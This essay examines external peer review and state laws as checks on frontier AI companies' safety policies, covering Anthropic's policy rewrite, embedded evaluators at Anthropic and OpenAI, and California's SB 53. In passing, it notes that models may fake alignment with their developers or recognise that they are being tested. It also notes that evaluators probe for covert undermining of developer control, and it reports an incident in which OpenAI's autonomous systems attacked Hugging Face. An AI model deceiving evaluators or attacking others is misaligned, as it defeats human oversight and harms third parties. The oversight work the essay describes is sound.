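# Peer review and state intervention as checks on frontier AI safety policies

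## What frontier AI safety policies are, and why it is hard to hold companies to them

A frontier AI safety policy is a company's published set of rules for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable AI models. It lists the dangers the company watches for, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take as its models come closer to posing them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Californian law uses the term "frontier AI framework". For most of their short history, each company was the only judge of whether it had followed its own policy. Both critics and companies have proposed that qualified outsiders review the policies and the evidence behind them, or that the state make the policies binding and step in when they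 fail.

The idea of a frontier AI safety policy came in 2023 from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a policy.

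### From test result to safeguard

Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company must add safeguards or stop. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Nine policies contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

In 2025, for example, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them. To look for that ability in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, Anthropic's staff ran trials to see how much novices gained from using it, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks.

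Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had begun to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly. This ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low, but it fell well short of proof that the risk was high. In May 2025 the company switched on a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as a precaution. Separate AI systems called classifiers began to screen users' requests and the model's answers. Trusted users could apply for exemptions, and outsiders could earn rewards for finding ways round the filters. Anthropic also strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

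So Anthropic put the safeguards in place before anyone had proved they were needed, which is the purpose of a precautionary rule. But its own staff had picked the tests, read the results and decided which safeguards were enough. The company could also change the standard, and in the same month, May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, according to its public change log (2026).

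Other companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI measures how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI, and considers attackers with low to medium resources. So the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

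It is harder to decide what a company must do when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic first promised, in its 2023 policy, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its precautions fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

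Even the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor racing towards disaster. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

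On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this structure. For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most at the threshold for automated AI research, defined as the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal the model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic itself undertakes to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work, assess its models' behaviour and publish risk reports. In a risk report, a company assesses, with evidence, how much risk its models pose and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may conclude that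 the risk is high. Anthropic now issues a report every three to six months, along with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, but in narrower circumstances. It will hold one back if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their models are safe and it cannot yet do the same. Neither case covers the more likely situation, a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards.

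Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal and later led the rewriting at Anthropic, gave several reasons. The next thresholds would have required protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it without pausing, potentially for years. In Karnofsky's view, a pause by one company would achieve little, because some competitors close behind would treat it as an opportunity. It would also fail as a warning, because Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. A company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

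The last reason concerns honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of those thresholds, though in Karnofsky's view the company made no unreasonable calls. This insider account suggests that when a company applies a strict rule to itself, the rule can corrupt the measurements it depends on. That is also a reason to have someone else do the measuring, though Karnofsky does not press the point.

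Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people relied on the company's promise to pause. Mowshowitz does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it said it would, and credits it for revising the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it later. When a critic objected that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a reply to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gained goodwill and recruits from that belief, and that its reversal makes later promises by any laboratory less credible. A second Mowshowitz essay, *Dive Into The Details*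 (2026), argues that if the new policy's standard is a "strong argument" for safety, Anthropic decides which arguments about its own models are strong.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. The charge is therefore stronger against what staff told people than against the text, which had an exit clause. But the text did change. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. They think it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place. They also note that it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides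 what to redact, and so is "grading its own homework". Anthropic did not need consent from anyone outside its own governance to make these changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up.

Anthropic used the new arrangement in November 2026, after issuing four further versions of its policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the automated-research threshold counts as met if the company expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, even if a model has not yet done anything. On 10 November the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold on that basis, Nicholas Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay.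 According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, Anthropic put back pre-training of its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lisa Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Derek Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

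Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. Six weeks of delay is some evidence against his prediction that it wouldn't. But outsiders have little way to judge the cost, and Anthropic began the delay voluntarily and can end it at any time.

### What twelve policies commit companies to

Even so, Anthropic's policy scored highest when Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, compared all twelve. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% meant that the policy did not mention the matter. They gave firm wording such as "we will" a higher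 score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two other researchers then checked every score for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Score for risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
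| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A policy that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science explains only part of the shortfall. The gap between this combined policy and the median was widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. The combined policy would have scored 75% there, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also 0%. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

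Vague wording is as much of a problem as the omissions. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most serious actions, including halting development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. It is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate". Companies also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards later, which leaves nothing to assess now. Several measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall at all of them. Specific commitments can also be dropped. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's figures on cyber tests, and the final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out.

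These scores measure written policies, so a careless company with a polished policy could outscore a careful one with a terse policy. Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing. The ranking deserves less weight than the gaps the companies share. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks beyond the policies, gave Meta 5%, while this study gave it 21%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. And the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite.

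### Kinds of check

In external review, or peer review, qualified people outside a company assess its safety policy or the evidence given under it. This differs from testing, which measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Reviewers use such results as evidence to judge whether the company drew the right conclusions and acted on them.

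A compliance review checks whether a company does what its policy says, while an adequacy review checks whether following the policy would keep risk acceptably low. For example, after its first year under its own policy, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. A compliance reviewer would have recorded a small breach. An adequacy reviewer would have asked whether three months was a safe interval. Anthropic decided that question alone and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

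An audit is a formal external review against stated criteria, usually ending in an opinion that others, such as investors or regulators, may rely on. Policies full of "may" and "as appropriate" contain few criteria that an auditor can check.

The terms of access determine what a reviewer can find out and publish. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from a reviewer's published report. Anthropic held such a right over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used it and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

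### How far the state can go

Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be one in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. If the state is to act as that judge, or appoint it, its involvement can take these forms, from the lightest to the heaviest:

- Disclosure. Companies must publish their policies and report on them, and the state may penalise those that break their own rules. California and the European Union have begun here.
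- Compulsory audit. Companies must submit to outside auditors. In some proposals these are independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses or recognises to check AI developers.
- Government examination. Officials test the models or inspect the evidence themselves. In the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, by agreement with their developers.
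- Power to stop. The state has legal authority to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or to halt its training or internal use.
- Takeover. The state assumes control of a developer or of its models.

A single law can combine several of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. It rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

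## The case for external review agreed with the companies

A company can have outsiders check its safety claims without waiting for a law. It signs an agreement with a reviewer, shows the reviewer models and documents that it keeps from the public, and lets the reviewer publish a judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such agreements in 2026.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them. Some of that evidence could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. An external reviewer who has read the private evidence can tell everyone else whether it supports the company's conclusion.

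Outsiders also find weaknesses that insiders miss or tolerate. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for involving outsiders.

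Such a finding is most useful before the company acts on its own opinion. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the model had already been public for weeks. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without those weeks of uneventful use, evidence that was not available before the release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need access to models much earlier. Until recently, they often received only the final version shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not reveal, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites the 2026 incident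 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that testing the final version could not have caught a problem that arose so early in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but its point about timing holds for any outside tester.

Directors and employees need an outside opinion too. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that senior managers, board members and staff on other projects often cannot see whether their own company is following its policy. Rivals could also use the reviews. Anthropic's promise to match safer competitors depends on strong evidence of those competitors' safety, and credible outside reviews are one of the few ways it could get it.

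The last advantage is speed. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Few legislatures could have acted in two months. Nobody yet knows what access a reviewer needs or how a reviewer should report, so legislators writing a law today would have to guess. Under voluntary agreements, companies and reviewers can try different arrangements and learn which ones work.

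### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a voluntary review, though it covers only compliance and leaves adequacy aside.

They expect such reviews to improve compliance, based on evidence from other industries. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Publishing the results might also reduce the pressure on companies to release untested models, since each would know more about its rivals' precautions.

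Homewood and colleagues also describe several drawbacks. One is that reviewers learn where a company's security is weak. They cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, limiting access by role and keeping documents in supervised rooms. Homewood and colleagues add that reviewers may also find security holes, so the net effect on security could be positive.

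Reviews also take staff time and fees, some of which are the same for a small company as for a large one. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and a clean report could then mislead the company as well as the public. Employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement. The company may also withhold information for legal reasons, because a review showing that it knew of a danger and did little could help to prove negligence in court. Private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help, but the company has to provide them.

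Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models, but as of 2025 had never done a compliance review. Consultants and security auditors also know little about frontier AI, while specialist AI auditors mostly examine products built on the models. Law firms can offer legal privilege over their findings, which protects the company but also makes the findings easier to withhold from everyone else. Homewood and colleagues favour combining an accounting firm with AI specialists, although this makes contracts more complicated and responsibility for the result less clear.

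Reviewers could look at four tiers of information:

- Structural: organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, which show how a company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural: internal reports and records of approvals, which show whether the intended processes exist.
- Operational: staff interviews, meetings and messages, which show whether people follow the processes.
- Technical: test results, system logs and the models themselves, which let a reviewer check claims directly.

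Each tier gives more assurance than the one before and exposes more of the company's secrets.

The reviewer then needs a way to judge compliance. Grading the policy sentence by sentence takes little work, but reviewers could easily disagree about whether a company has kept a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback". A more exact method turns each promise into controls, which are specific measures that either exist or do not, and the reviewer tests a random sample of them. If a company promises to keep its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people to monitor it, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. A third method grades the maturity of each process on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized", with the third level as the usual target. The company or a firm it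 hires sets the criteria for both of the more exact methods before the review begins, so the company keeps some influence over how strict the review will be.

After the review, the company could publish nothing, announce that a review took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. In the nuclear industry, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its findings confidential, though a plant may disclose that it has had a review. Companies must also decide whether a breach should delay a release and how often to repeat the review. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

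| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the policy as written | Light set of controls | Full set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary privately | Publish a summary; share detailed results privately |
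| After a breach | No delay | Hold back some steps until the company has put a few key areas right | Hold back some steps until it has put the key areas right |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would achieve very little. Accountants who know little about frontier AI would read organisation charts and minutes, and the public would learn only that they had done so. The comprehensive package is a serious examination, but the company still decides which areas are "key", and no outsider can make it wait.

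### How review works under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's main form of external review asks outsiders to judge the reasoning in its risk reports and the overall level of risk, not just compliance. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires this review only when two conditions are both met. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reasonable outside researcher could not tell whether to agree with it.

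Anthropic judges both conditions itself, although any one of four parties can find the redactions significant: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. The company went beyond this minimum when METR reviewed its February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low.

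Anthropic's management chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board and the trust. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family or romantic ties to its staff.

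Reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous its analysis is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. METR organized its review of the sabotage report under these headings. Reviewers also judge Anthropic's redactions, including whether any of the redacted material bears on their disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

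The weak point of Anthropic's external review is its timing. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved the report and made their decision about the models. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. The policy does not require the reviewer's agreement before a release.

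Anthropic later expanded the trust's role. Under version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, the trust can request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer, and it receives regular briefings, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Management therefore no longer has sole control over when a review happens. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and it still cannot turn a reviewer's objection into a veto.

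### Putting reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, describes giving them access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents to the public.

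Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station resident inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison explains the working method well, since an inspector who is there every day sees decisions before the bank writes them up in polished reports. But it is misleading about authority, because Anthropic's evaluators are there by agreement and can only advise and publish, without a bank supervisor's legal power to be on site and order changes.

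On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that METR's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

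In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, OpenAI divided the work differently, giving each of four assessors a defined subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, setting its own priorities within the access agreed. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch behaviour such as deception.

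Three of these agreements can be compared clause by clause.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records |
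| Company's power over the text | No veto; may require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | May request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | May request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the reviewer may disclose about the limits | What kind of material Anthropic redacted, and whether the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

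Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models.

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises, and it can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Under their arrangement, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It is unclear whether a reviewer on such terms can stay independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work.

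The rules on talking to staff differ most. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake or a misunderstanding as fact. It also means that an employee who wants to warn an outsider may have to do so with the company's knowledge. As a safeguard, Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm and explain how that limits its conclusions.

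The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the reasons for embedding. Apollo argued that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before the public has it. The ban keeps Transluce's findings about those models from the public. The complete findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

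### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She values these interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

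Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but agrees that they do not fulfil the pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, which asks companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

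OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

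The critics are right that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, although OpenAI's answer is a fair reason for a pilot to start small. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access. That would be a better test of the pledge, but the details are not final.

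### What reviewers can publish

Giving reviewers wide access does not guarantee that the public learns much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that predated the October announcement. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

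METR published its larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November. This time, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk.

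The most likely explanation is the difference in access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the risk report and had little confidential information to reveal, while the November team had seen a great deal of private data. If that is right, reviews based on deeper access will tend to have more missing, whatever the contract allows.

METR tries to limit the damage by disclosing the gaps, so readers know roughly how much they must take on trust. Its right to disclose Anthropic's redactions follows the approach to risk assessment that it published on 14 October 2026. In the November study, it also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

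*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) treats that trust as the central problem. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence in several ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

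Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy and test each other's safety methods, which they now rarely describe in enough detail. Scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR itself withheld its prompts and code when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

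Homewood and colleagues, by contrast, can accept private evidence because their reviewer gives a verdict, much as a financial auditor signs off accounts without publishing the ledgers. This works if there are agreed criteria and the public has reason to trust the reviewer. Frontier AI has few agreed criteria, so Cotra's position is stronger for now. The lack of criteria also makes the November redactions damaging, because they removed much of the material outside scientists would need to form their own view.

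### Companies outside the agreements

External review by agreement covers only the companies that agree to it. In May 2025 Homewood and colleagues named two that had promised to commission compliance reviews, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were not among them. All three had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, but the promise there to review their own internal accountability and governance is much weaker than a promise to let in an outside reviewer.

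METR has also tried a common assessment of several companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. That may have been necessary to get rivals to take part, but it removes the reputational pressure that would make a lagging company improve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

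Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices to evaluators in late 2026. Their policies had already received the two highest scores when Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

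## The case for laws that make companies publish their policies and keep to them

A law can apply to companies that never signed an agreement with a reviewer. Under the lightest kind of law, a company writes its own safety policy and must publish and follow it. If it breaks the policy, the state can sue it for a fine. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since September 2025. The European Union also has companies write safety policies, but it backs them with a general legal duty to control the risk.

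Such a law makes a company's promises legally binding without requiring officials to decide what the company should promise. When Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, nobody outside the company could do anything about it. If such a law had covered that deadline, an attorney general could have sued.

### Why the companies write the rules

California arrived at this approach after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it was ill-suited to the pace of technological change. He then convened a group of researchers, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles under the motto "trust but verify"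 without backing a particular bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since developed the argument by describing an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. A disclosure law is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain some power to check the companies' claims.

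Detailed rules can become outdated, as Anthropic's biology tests show. A law written in 2023 might well have required the kind of quick tests that have since become too easy for Anthropic's models. Companies would have had to keep running them until the legislature amended the law, whereas a company that writes its own policy can replace them at once. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

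Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI, two of the companies concerned. Another co-author, Michael Chen, works at the Californian office that receives companies' reports under the law. The report says that, even with the law, California still needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

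The argument from speed is also limited. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for transparency rules as an interim step while experts spent what could be "months to years" agreeing on safety standards. Not knowing how to test a model is a good reason to delay prescribing tests, but a poor reason to delay requiring an internal auditor or a named risk executive, which other industries have had for decades.

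Another reason to favor these laws is that they can pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard. Support from a regulated company makes a law easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little the company was not already doing.

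### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but only large ones can be fined under the law.

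The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped its developer's or user's control.

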